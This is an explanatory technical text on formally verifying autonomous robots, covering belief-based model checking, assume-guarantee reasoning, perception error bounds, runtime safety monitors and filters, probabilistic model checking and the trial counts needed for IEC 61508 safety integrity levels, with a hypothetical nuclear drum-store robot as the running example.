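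A broken scanner can have the same effect, but this check won't reveal it, because during model checking the percepts come from a simulated environment. The wording of the requirement can help here. Dennis and colleagues replace "nothing bad ever happens" with □B ¬bad, which they read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Strictly, these are different requirements. An agent with no information never believes that something bad is happening, but it doesn't believe that everything is fine either. Their cruise control requirement takes the stricter form, since the car must believe "safe" before it accelerates. A similar rule for the store would be:

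□(A move_to → B path_clear)

A robot that moves only while it believes "path clear" will stay where it is if its scanner stops working, provided the software withdraws that belief when readings stop arriving. As a result, the robot will sometimes stop unnecessarily. A scanner that wrongly reports a clear path can still cause a collision.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster respond to this gap by dividing the verification of an autonomous system into two tasks: analysing whether the system makes only correct choices given its beliefs, and analysing how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. Their own method covers only the choices, and they expect the analysis of beliefs to need more complex techniques where the information is continuous and uncertain. This division is reasonable, but a certifier who receives only the analysis of choices cannot tell from it how often the robot will be wrong about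 its surroundings.

### Adding assumptions about the world

A proof about choices can support a conclusion about outcomes if developers add assumptions about everything outside the agent. The satellite that has to stay on a set path in orbit is a good example. The developers would have liked to prove that it always believes it is on the path, but they couldn't, because a leaking fuel line might push it off. They could prove that once the agent believes the satellite has left the path, it eventually intends to return:

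□(B ¬on_path → ◊I on_path)

Whether the agent ever notices that the satellite has drifted is a question about the sensors and needs separate evidence.

An attempt to prove a stronger claim, that the satellite always returns to its path under suitable conditions, exposed the bug in which it tried to go to two places at once. The agent's beliefs could all have been true at the time, since the satellite was off its path and another position had been requested. Better sensors would not have helped, so only an analysis of the agent's choices could find this fault.

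The table shows how the conclusion changes with the assumptions. Dennis and colleagues describe a step for a satellite's place in a formation, and the third row applies that step to the path.

| What the developers assume | What follows |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the satellite moves | If the agent believes it is off the path, it eventually intends to return |
| Moving to the path eventually leads the agent to believe it is there, and path maintenance preserves that belief | From some point on, the agent always believes it is on the path |
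| In addition, whenever the agent believes it is on the path, it really is | From some point on, the satellite really stays on the path |
| Some thruster faults are beyond repair | Eventually the agent either always believes it is on the path or has told ground control about a problem |

For the search-and-rescue robot, AJPF established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in all nine squares. Dennis and colleagues then assumed that the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, that it believes it sees a person exactly when they share a square, and that the person stays still. If the robot never saw anyone, it would eventually visit all nine squares, including the person's, and see the person there, which is a contradiction. The robot therefore finds the person. The proof fails if the person can move, since they could go from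 a square the robot hasn't searched to one it has.

Another of their examples adds a second robot that lifts rubble. They checked each robot separately. If the searcher believes it has found someone, it eventually sends the lifter a message. If the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes the person is free. Together with the assumption that every message arrives, these results imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that person is free. Checking the robots one at a time also requires a much smaller search than checking them together.

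In a more realistic version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. The developers can't prove that this ever happens, because there may be too much rubble. They had to assume that whenever the lifter intends to free someone, it eventually believes the rubble is clear:

□(I free → ◊B clear) → (B message_received → ◊B free)

Everything inside the brackets refers to the lifter. The assumption that the lifting works contains most of the physical difficulty of the rescue. AJPF verified that the lifter's program does its part if that assumption holds.

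### When an assumption fails

Computer scientists call this method assume-guarantee reasoning. They first show that one component has the desired property if its surroundings behave in a certain way. Then they show that the surroundings do behave that way, and the two results together give a proof about the whole system.

If an assumption is false, the proof remains valid but no longer applies to the situation. Suppose the searcher's message to the lifter gets lost. The separate proofs about the two programs still hold, because the searcher sent the message and the lifter would have acted on it. But the lifter doesn't come for the person under the rubble. The developers no longer have a guarantee about the outcome, though the person may still be saved if somebody else hears them shouting.

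Researchers often don't state their assumptions clearly. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers on the control, verification and monitoring of systems that combine software with physical parts. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by type. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, with 27% of the labels. Only 8.5% of the assumption labels concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8% for the mathematical model of the system. The true share for perception is probably higher, because some assumptions about it were hidden inside the models. Li and colleagues still conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so.

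Some assumptions can't be confirmed before the robot starts work. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that developers can't settle assumptions about the surroundings until they know what those will be, and proposes a program that checks the assumptions while the system runs. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a monitor that examines a robot's inputs before and after each step and lists the assumptions they violate.

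A monitor like this could detect that a message had gone unanswered or that a supposedly stationary person had moved. It is much less useful for checking the sensors' accuracy. If it relies on the same laser scanner as the robot, it will miss the same pallet, so developers would need a second sensor that fails in different circumstances.

### How well can engineers bound perception errors?

Many robots now use neural networks to interpret camera images or laser scans, which makes it hard to prove that their beliefs are accurate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a way to calculate the weakest assumption about a network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. The researchers considered it infeasible to prove that the network meets this assumption, because the network is too complex and the sensors and surroundings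 are too hard to model. Instead, they used the assumption to monitor the network's outputs.

Another approach is to measure the errors and include them in the proof. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this with a statistical method called conformal prediction. A simple version takes the largest perception error from each of 99 recorded runs. If a new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th-smallest recorded error. That recorded error becomes the bound, and a program calculates every position the robot could reach if its perception error stays within it.

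One of their test cases was a model racing car, a tenth of full size, that uses a laser scanner and a neural network to drive round a corner. They generated 4,000 runs and used half to set the error bounds and half to test them. Perception was worst near the corner, so they divided the track into regions with separate bounds to avoid applying the worst error everywhere. With the track divided finely enough, they could show with 95% confidence that the car stays more than 20 centimetres from the walls. In the test runs, perception errors stayed within the bounds 97% to 98% of the time.

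The drum-store robot needs this kind of evidence about its beliefs. Suppose the robot must stay at least 50 centimetres from the drums, and a similar analysis shows that its distance estimates are wrong by at most 8 centimetres in 95% of patrols. The developers could then set the "too close" warning to trigger whenever the measured distance falls below 58 centimetres. In that 95% of patrols, the agent would always receive the warning before the robot came within 50 centimetres of the drums, and AJPF could verify what the agent does next.

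These guarantees have serious limits, however. The racing car result covers five seconds of driving (50 steps at ten steps a second), and each full analysis took roughly 150 to 230 hours. The result also assumes that the wheels never slip. A 95% guarantee allows the errors to exceed the bound in one run out of 20, which is far too often for a robot that patrols every day if an error of that size could cause serious harm. To limit the chance to one in a million, this simple version of the method would need at least 999,999 recorded runs, and the bound would then be the largest error in any of them.

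The new runs must also resemble the recorded ones. If the store changes its lighting or starts wrapping its pallets in plastic, the old bound may no longer hold. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to deal with this kind of problem in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* by combining the proof with a validation of the perception model it uses. So far they have tested the method on an artificial example and on Mountain Car, a standard simulation of an underpowered car climbing a hill.

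The newest work replaces the sensor with a learned model. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) presents a procedure for bounding the model's possible outputs and the controller's responses to them. The result holds for the robot itself only if the learned model covers what the real camera would see. Geng and colleagues consider it an open question whether such substitutes are valid.

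These methods replace the assumption that the sensors are correct with the weaker assumption that future errors will resemble past ones, or that a learned model is a good substitute for a camera. Engineers can at least test these assumptions with new data. But the experiments deal with errors in quantities such as position and heading. The drum-store robot also has to form beliefs such as "this person is a colleague" or "this liquid is harmful", and a bound in centimetres doesn't apply to those. The developers would need to measure how often the robot gets each belief wrong in the store where it will work.

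## Verified safety systems around unverified controllers

Developers rarely have measured error rates for every belief a robot forms, and much of its software may come from unverified packages. They can still limit the harm the robot does by adding a safety system, a separate component that monitors the main controller and can override it. If the safety system is small enough to verify, developers can leave the main controller unverified and can replace it without repeating the safety system's proof.

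### Taking over from the main controller

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its components as a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. In the drum store, the high-performance controller could be a neural network that steers from camera images, and the safe controller could be a few lines of code that stop the robot.

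The hard part is switching to the safe controller early enough that it has room to brake, but not so early that the robot gets very little done. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) presents a monitor that calculates every position the vehicle could reach in the near future. The safe controller takes over if any of these positions overlaps an obstacle or a position that another vehicle could reach.

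In the original design, both the monitor and the safe controller must be trustworthy. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that a provably safe controller can be hard to build, and proposes a version that stays safe even if the backup controller contains mistakes. Other systems correct the main controller's commands instead of replacing it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) calls this runtime shielding and uses "runtime assurance" for switching to a verified fallback.

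An emergency stop is simpler than any of these. It is usually a button that cuts the power, so it needs no software. But somebody has to notice the danger and press it in time, and in a waste store that person is watching through a camera.

Some runtime monitors only raise an alarm. *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*, a thread on a forum for ROS developers, describes one such monitor. It could originally override speed commands, but its developer rebuilt it as a passive observer after feedback from other users. It now publishes a warning when, for example, the wheels slip or the robot's position estimate jumps. These warnings help engineers find faults, but the monitor does not stop a robot that is about to hit a drum.

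Developers can also verify the main controller, as Dennis and colleagues did with their cruise control agent. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) build a small model checker into a robot's code to plan several moves ahead, so that the robot can get round obstacles and out of dead ends. Their method assumes that the surroundings stay still and that the laser scanner's errors stay within a known bound. If either assumption fails, the robot needs another safeguard.

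### Safety instrumented functions

Chemical plants, oil and gas installations and nuclear sites already use automatic protection that is separate from ordinary control. Engineers call it a safety instrumented function (SIF), which takes a specific action when a dangerous condition arises. For example, a SIF might close a tank's inlet valve when the tank is nearly full, whatever the ordinary control system is doing.

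*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) describes a guard for a robot as "diverse, independent and segregated" from the robot's control system, sensors and actuators. Diversity means that the guard and the control system use different technology, so one design mistake is unlikely to affect both. Independence means that a failure in the control system doesn't disable the guard. Segregation keeps the two physically apart, so a single leak or short circuit doesn't destroy both.

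Anderson and Dennis designed two guards for an imaginary robot boat that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. One is a set of whiskers around the hull. When a whisker touches something, a microswitch opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. This guard is crude, because the boat can't then steer away or reverse, but it is simple enough that engineers can predict its behaviour and estimate how often it will fail.

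The other guard is a rule-based program that can take evasive action. It reacts if either a neural network that interprets camera images or a separate ultrasonic or laser sensor detects an obstacle, so it does not have to rely on the neural network. A timer stops the boat completely if the program takes too long to respond.

Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that the whiskers would be acceptable now. They consider the program feasible only in the medium term, because the tools for verifying it are academic software and depend on Java, which is a poor choice for a system that must respond on time. They also warn that a guard that trips too often wears out its components and encourages the operator to ignore or disable it. Two sensors that can each trigger the guard make this worse, since a false alarm from either one will trip it.

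### A one-plan safety system for the Scout Mini

Benjumea and colleagues built a SIF of the programmed kind for their Scout Mini. The robot's main controller uses `move_base`, a standard ROS program that plans a path and sends speed commands. Sensor noise or an error in the robot's estimated position can lead it to plan an unsafe movement. The SIF is a Gwendolen agent with a single plan:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
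```

A Java program reads the laser scans and adds the belief "too close" if the shortest distance in a scan is below 5 centimetres. The agent then sends a stop message and adds the belief that it has stopped. The message goes to an interceptor, a small Python program between `move_base` and the wheels. The interceptor normally passes on speed commands unchanged, but after a stop message it replaces them with zero.

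To verify the agent, the team rewrote its requirement in the structured English of FRET, a requirements tool developed at NASA. FRET translated it into temporal logic, and the team added belief operators so that AJPF could check it against every sequence of percepts from a simulated environment:

□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)

AJPF can't check Python, so the team modelled the interceptor's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny proved that the modelled interceptor starts with no stop requested, correctly records each message about stopping, and outputs zero speed while a stop is in force and the original command otherwise.

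The team then gave the robot a mission to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. In the simulated waste store, the robot came too close to walls and objects so often that the team had to adjust the settings of `move_base`, and the SIF still intervened several times. In the laboratory, the team moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. These results show that the parts work together, but the team doesn't report how many runs it made, so readers can't estimate how often the SIF would fail.

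The prototype also falls short of the independence desirable at a nuclear site, as Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge. The agent runs outside ROS and uses a different programming language from the main controller, which gives some diversity. But both use the same laser scanner, computer and robot base, so neither can detect an obstacle that the scanner misses. The team would ideally use separate processors and additional sensors. The operating system is also not certified for safety work. Nuclear site operators or regulators would have to accept AJPF and Dafny before anyone relied on their results.

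### What the proofs establish

The AJPF result is weaker than it first appears because the agent's plan adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the stop message, without checking the wheels. The requirement would therefore hold even if the robot kept moving. A better design would derive "stopped" from the robot's measured speed. The developers would then have to assume that a stop message stops the robot, but that assumption would be explicit and testable.

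The proof also allows any amount of delay before stopping. The original requirement was to stop immediately, and FRET can express deadlines, but AJPF can't check them, so the team used "eventually" instead. They suggest that future work could check the timing with other tools.

The check may have a more basic problem, because the simulated environment printed in the paper supplies "stopped" at random but never "too close". If the full program does the same, the agent never believes it is too close during the check, and the requirement holds trivially. Trying to prove □¬B too_close would reveal this, and the developers could fix it by supplying "too close" at random too. An agent with one plan this simple would very probably pass the corrected check.

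The Dafny proofs apply to a model, and nobody has proved that the Python program matches it. The model also delays stops, because a stop message only sets a flag and the zero speed isn't sent until the next speed command arrives. If `move_base` sends ten commands a second, the delay can be as long as a tenth of a second.

### Stopping within five centimetres

At half a metre per second, a tenth of a second is all the time the robot has before it covers 5 centimetres. Its stopping distance is:

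d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t is the total delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The table shows the deceleration needed to stop within 5 centimetres when travelling at half a metre per second.

| Total delay | Distance covered before braking | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 cm | 2.5 m/s² |
| 25 ms | 1.25 cm | 3.3 m/s² |
| 50 ms | 2.5 cm | 5 m/s² |
| 75 ms | 3.75 cm | 10 m/s² |
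| 100 ms | 5 cm | Impossible |

The delay includes the wait for the next laser scan, the calculation, the messages between programs and the response of the motors. A scanner that makes 20 scans a second can add 50 milliseconds before any software runs. The robot would then have to brake at about half the acceleration of free fall, which is hard to achieve with tyres on a smooth floor.

A robot moving at 0.5 m/s, with a total delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², needs 22.5 centimetres to stop, so a threshold of 5 centimetres is unrealistic at that speed. At 0.1 m/s, with the same delay and braking, it needs only 2.5 centimetres. A guard can also vary the permitted speed with the distance. Watanabe's *safety limiter* describes a ROS program that predicts the robot's motion in a straight line and limits its speed to avoid a collision.

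The developers also have to decide where to measure the 5 centimetres from. A laser scanner measures distance from itself, so the robot's body could touch a drum before any reading falls below 5 centimetres. The software can correct for the size of the body, but the code printed in the paper doesn't show whether it does.

### Clearing a stop

Benjumea and colleagues describe two incompatible ways for the robot to start moving again. According to their text, the interceptor resumes passing on speed commands when it receives no new stop messages. In their Dafny model, a stop lasts until a message with the value "false" arrives. The Java code printed in the paper sends only "true".

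If the interceptor behaves like the model, and no other program sends "false", the first stop is permanent. This is safe in terms of collisions, but somebody has to reset the robot. If they have to enter the store to do so, they will be exposed to the radiation that the robot was supposed to spare them.

If the interceptor behaves as the text describes, it needs a time limit after which it treats silence as permission to move, but the Dafny model has no such limit. A crash in the safety system would then look the same to the interceptor as a clear path. The same problem could occur without a crash, because the agent's plan runs when the belief "too close" first appears and so might send only one stop message while the robot waits beside a drum. The project's code is public, so a reviewer could check which description is right.

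A safer interceptor would work like the agent's "path clear" rule, passing on commands only while it keeps receiving a "clear" message, for example every 50 milliseconds. But it would cause more unnecessary stops, so Anderson and Dennis's warning about operators disabling the guard applies here too.

### Safe states

A safety system needs a safe state to put the robot into. For a wheeled robot this is usually standing still, but Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a stopped robot may be in a dangerous place. In the drum store, it could be standing in a spreading liquid, close to a strong radiation source, or in the aisle people need to escape through.

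The team wants a future version of the SIF to drive the robot back to a door, using waypoints stored in the safety system. They note that a simple hardware cut-off could do what the present SIF does, but could not do this. Returning to a door is much harder to verify than stopping. The SIF would need to locate the robot and find a clear route, tasks for which the main controller uses unverified software. Using that software would take away the SIF's independence, and giving the SIF its own would mean it was no longer small.

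An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller rolls the aircraft and pulls up in a predefined way. This gets the aircraft out of immediate danger, but it still has to land, so a pilot or another controller has to take over afterwards.

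A legged robot may need working software just to stay upright. If a guard cuts the power in the middle of a step, the robot can fall onto a person or a drum. A command to stand still is safer, but only if the balance controller works, and that may be the component that has failed. Lowering the body to the floor is probably the best fallback for a four-legged robot, though it takes time and needs a clear patch of floor. Developers therefore have to define the safe state for each robot and location, and should cover the case in which the fallback is unavailable.

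### Guarding learned controllers

Many recent safety systems are for robots driven by vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using run-time protection alongside verification, particularly while realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

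In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), Agarwal and Raghunathan tested a filter for robot arms driven by the VLA model π0.5. At the start of each task, a vision-language model names an object that the arm must not disturb, and a detector finds it in the camera images. The filter then follows the object and adjusts each of π0.5's commands to keep the gripper, wrist and forearm away from it.

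The filter uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the arm is outside the forbidden region and zero at its edge. It requires:

ḣ ≥ −αh

In this formula, ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. If h is the distance to a stationary object, the arm's approach speed can be at most α times that distance. Agarwal and Raghunathan set α to 10 per second, which in this simple case allows 0.5 metres per second at 5 centimetres and 0.1 metres per second at 1 centimetre. The filter outputs the command closest to the model's original command that satisfies the condition.

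The researchers ran 624 simulated episodes in each of six conditions, five of which had a moving object. An episode counted as a collision if the arm disturbed the object by more than a millimetre while doing its task. They also ran 32 episodes on a real arm, 16 with the filter and 16 without it.

| Outcome | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: collision | 65.62% | 27.27% |
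| Simulation: collision with recorded contact between arm and object | 53.85% | 13.17% |
| Simulation: task completed | 62.93% | 61.38% |
| Simulation: task completed without a collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |
| Real arm: touched the object | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Real arm: task completed | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The filter helps, but a collision rate of 27% would be unacceptable near radioactive waste. Better perception would prevent only some of these collisions. In the condition where the object moved furthest, the rate was 22.44% with the filter's own perception and 18.43% when the filter received the object's exact shape and movement. The mathematical guarantee assumes a stationary object, exact measurements and continuous control. The real system has none of these, so Agarwal and Raghunathan treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result.

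Two features of this filter would be serious faults in a SIF. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the filter executes the VLA model's original command, so it gives no protection in the most difficult situations. The researchers suggest adding a safe fallback. The filter also depends on another learned model to name the object. In six of the 624 episodes in one condition, that model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded the wrong object.

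*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) treats nearly everything its depth sensors detect as an obstacle, so it doesn't have to name hazards. Its filter covers the whole arm and whatever the arm is holding. In 1,600 simulated episodes, the filter raised the share without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, but the robot completed its task without a collision in only 52.1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Agarwal and Raghunathan's, because the two papers count collisions differently. Some collisions remained because the sensors missed the obstacle or a held object slipped in the gripper, and others came from the way the simulator handles contact. The paper also shows the filter working on a real arm while a person reaches into its workspace, but gives no failure rates for that.

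One reason for the unfinished tasks is that a filter can push the robot into situations that weren't in its model's training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* by training the model on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths. With the filter in place, the robot completed up to 90% of tasks safely, compared with 0% for the original models. The filter still prevents collisions, and the extra training helps the model continue the task after an intervention.

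These filters deal with distances, but many dangers are harder to measure. A vision-language model could in principle detect them, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests how well such models recognise a robot's failures. The best model had an overall accuracy of 75.8% but recognised only 56.4% of the failures. Another classified every harmless case correctly but caught only 1.6% of the failures.

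A guard can also check a task before the robot begins. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) presents a system that examines instructions for robots controlled by large language models. In tests, the system authorised no unsafe tasks. The language models used for comparison also authorised none, but they held back too many safe tasks to be practical.

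*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) raises the problem that a robot that can do many kinds of task may need a guard with an equally broad understanding of safety. Such a guard would be about as hard to verify as the robot's main controller. Having the robot ask a person whenever it is uncertain doesn't solve this, since frequent requests can overwhelm the operator and the robot won't ask if it is confident but wrong. The drum-store robot is easier to guard while it only patrols and measures, because its developers can express most of the dangers as distances and speeds. If they also let it move drums on spoken instructions, the guard would have to recognise a badly corroded drum before the robot lifted it.

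## Probability, timing and test evidence

AJPF can prove that the drum-store robot eventually backs away whenever it believes it is too close to something. The proof does not establish how often the robot gets too close, how fast it backs away, or how likely a broken sensor or motor is to stop it. Engineers can calculate these figures from a model, estimate them from simulated runs, or measure them in physical trials.

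### Calculating a chance from a model

In probabilistic model checking, the developer lists the states a system can be in and assigns a probability to each step between them. A tool then checks the model against properties in temporal logic, much as an ordinary model checker does, but the result can be a number (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2025). The simplest model is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the present state.

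Suppose the drum-store robot is always in one of three states: moving, blocked or stranded. A person has to fetch a stranded robot. Each minute, a moving robot has a 10% chance of becoming blocked, and a blocked robot has an 80% chance of getting free and a 20% chance of becoming stranded. These invented numbers are enough to work out which state the robot is likely to be in.

| Minutes | Moving | Blocked | Stranded |
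|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.873 | 0.089 | 0.038 |

Each row is calculated from the one above. After two minutes, for example, the chance of moving is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89. In PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, the query P=? [F<=3 stranded] computes the chance of reaching the stranded state within three steps, which is 0.038. Without a time limit the chance is 1, because a robot that patrols forever will eventually get stranded.

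The average time until that happens is more useful. Let m be the average number of minutes left for a moving robot and b the number for a blocked one:

m = 1 + 0.9m + 0.1b

b = 1 + 0.8m

Solving these gives m = 55 and b = 45, so the robot patrols for 55 minutes on average before someone has to fetch it. If a blocked robot's chance of becoming stranded were 10% instead of 20%, the average would be 110 minutes. An ordinary model checker would report only that the robot can get stranded, which is true in both cases.

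Models of real systems are much larger. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used models with more than ten billion states. They also note that the calculation can require a lot of computing when the probabilities are very low, as they often are in safety work.

### A nuclear inspection robot with three modes

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of model checking to the design of a nuclear inspection robot. The robot, a wheeled vehicle such as the Scout Mini, visits four waypoints and measures the radiation at each. A "safety wrapper" sits between the navigation software and the motors and has three modes. In Patrol mode, the robot drives at full speed. If the radiation exceeds a first threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution mode and slows the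 robot. Above a second threshold, it switches to Emergency Retrieval, in which the robot halts and waits for someone to recover it. The robot stops where it measured the dangerous level, so sending a person to recover it is risky.

For the yes-or-no questions, the team drew the software as state machines in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and checked them with a model checker called FDR. Their requirements include visiting the waypoints in order, following each radiation reading with the right speed command, and staying in Emergency Retrieval once there. They report two results in detail: the wrapper always has a possible next step, and it is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leaves it with the same options. Each check covered 209 states.

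The team then built a Markov chain in PRISM to ask how likely various outcomes were. The model uses these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of entering a forbidden zone on any move | 1% |
| Chance of warning-level radiation at the next waypoint | 8% |
| Chance of critical radiation at the next waypoint | 2% |
| Battery charge used per move | 20 points in Patrol, 10 in Caution |
| Charge below which the mission ends | 30% |

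The probabilities are constants in the code, and the paper gives no measurements or other source for them. The properties include the chance that the mission succeeds, the chance that the robot ever enters a forbidden zone, the chance of finishing within five steps, and the expected number of exposures to raised radiation.

The paper gives the whole model, which is small enough to solve by hand. Solving it shows 93.2% of missions reaching the last waypoint, 3.9% ending in a forbidden zone, and 2.9% ending in Emergency Retrieval. At 20 patrols a day, the robot would enter a forbidden zone about three times every four days. Doubling the assumed 1% chance per move raises the 3.9% to 7.6%. These figures illustrate the method, but they can't be used to judge a real robot until the inputs have been measured.

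The model also has a timing problem. When several commands are available in this kind of model, PRISM picks one at random. As a result, half the time after a critical reading, the navigation module moves the robot on before the wrapper reacts, and the next reading replaces the critical one. If the wrapper always reacted first, 5.8% of missions would end in Emergency Retrieval instead of 2.9%.

One of the properties has a related fault. The paper describes it as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers Emergency Retrieval, and writes it as:

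P>=1 [F (rad=2 & sw=2)]

Here rad=2 means critical radiation and sw=2 means Emergency Retrieval. The formula is false for the printed model because it requires every mission to reach a state with both, and most missions never encounter critical radiation. The intended guarantee would be closer to P>=1 [G (rad=2 => F sw=2)], where G means "always". That formula is also false, because the robot sometimes drives on before the wrapper reacts. The developers could repair the model by making the wrapper act before the robot's next move.

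### Checking a sample of runs

Statistical model checking generates random runs of a model until there are enough to estimate, within a chosen margin, the probability that a property holds. This avoids an exhaustive search, which needs rapidly more computation as the model grows.

*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for applying statistical model checking to robots built on ROS 2, the current generation of ROS. The developer describes each ROS 2 node and the robot's surroundings as state machines. The tool can read the robot's behaviour tree, a common way of organising its tasks, in its existing format. It translates all of this into a model that the checker can run.

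The team tried the checker on an assembly robot that sometimes drops the block it is carrying. The requirement was that the robot either finishes moving the block or starts recovering it in time. The checker estimated, with 95% confidence and a maximum error of 0.01, that the requirement held with a probability of 0.499. The recorded runs showed that the requirement failed because the robot stopped checking for a dropped block once the move began, and in the model the block fell half the time. The team changed one node of the behaviour tree so that the robot kept checking, and the estimate rose to 1. The check took less than a second on a laptop.

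An estimated success probability of 1 with a margin of 0.01 is still compatible with one failure in 100 runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, about 18,400 runs are enough for this margin at 95% confidence. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs would have only about a one-in-six chance of appearing in those runs. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases.

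Sampling is faster than exhaustive checking on large models. The team compared their sampling tool with BehaVerify, which checks behaviour trees exhaustively, on a robot moving around a grid. Their tool was slower on grids up to about 110 squares wide, but its running time grew linearly with grid size, while BehaVerify's grew exponentially. For the drum store, exhaustive checking suits the small safety system, and sampling suits a model of the whole robot.

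### Deadlines

Checking a deadline requires a model that includes a clock. Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, built one for five robots crossing the same floor. They require every action to take more than twice the interval between laser scans, a rule they borrowed by analogy from signal sampling theory. With a scan every 100 milliseconds and grid squares 25.5 centimetres wide, a robot must take more than 0.2 seconds to cross a square, so its speed must stay below 1.275 metres per second. The rule ensures that the robot gets at least two scans while crossing each square, but it doesn't prove that the robot can brake in time.

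In one of their tests, all five robots drove at 0.5 metres per second, well within the limit, and waited 1.5 seconds before looking for another route. The model checker found a possible collision after 6,816 states, because identical settings tend to bring robots to the same crossing at the same time. When the team simulated the same set-up in ROS 2, three of five runs finished without trouble. If two in five runs end in a collision, a developer who ran five simulations would have about an 8% chance of seeing no collisions.

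With more varied speeds and waiting times, the checker explored all 19,264 states in half a second and found no collision. All five simulations also passed. But the same team wrote the model and the simulation, adjusted each to match the other, and used no physical robots.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

Safety engineers specify how reliable a protective function must be by using bands of failure probability. The most widely used bands are the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the band gives the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, the band gives the number of dangerous failures per hour.

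Physical trials can test such a claim directly. If a function fails with probability p each time, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. To show that p is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 20 trials a day, that takes about four years.

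| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Failure-free trials to reach the band | Time at 20 a day | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 days | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 months | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4.1 years | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

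The first two levels look manageable, but a drum-store robot's stopping function probably belongs in the last column. The Scout Mini's safety system intervened several times in simulation, so a similar one would act far more than once a year. The 3/n rule also applies to hours, so showing that a robot meets even SIL 1 would take about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years for one robot running day and night. This is one reason IEC 61508 applies its numerical targets mainly to random hardware failures and, for software, mostly prescribes methods of development and checking.

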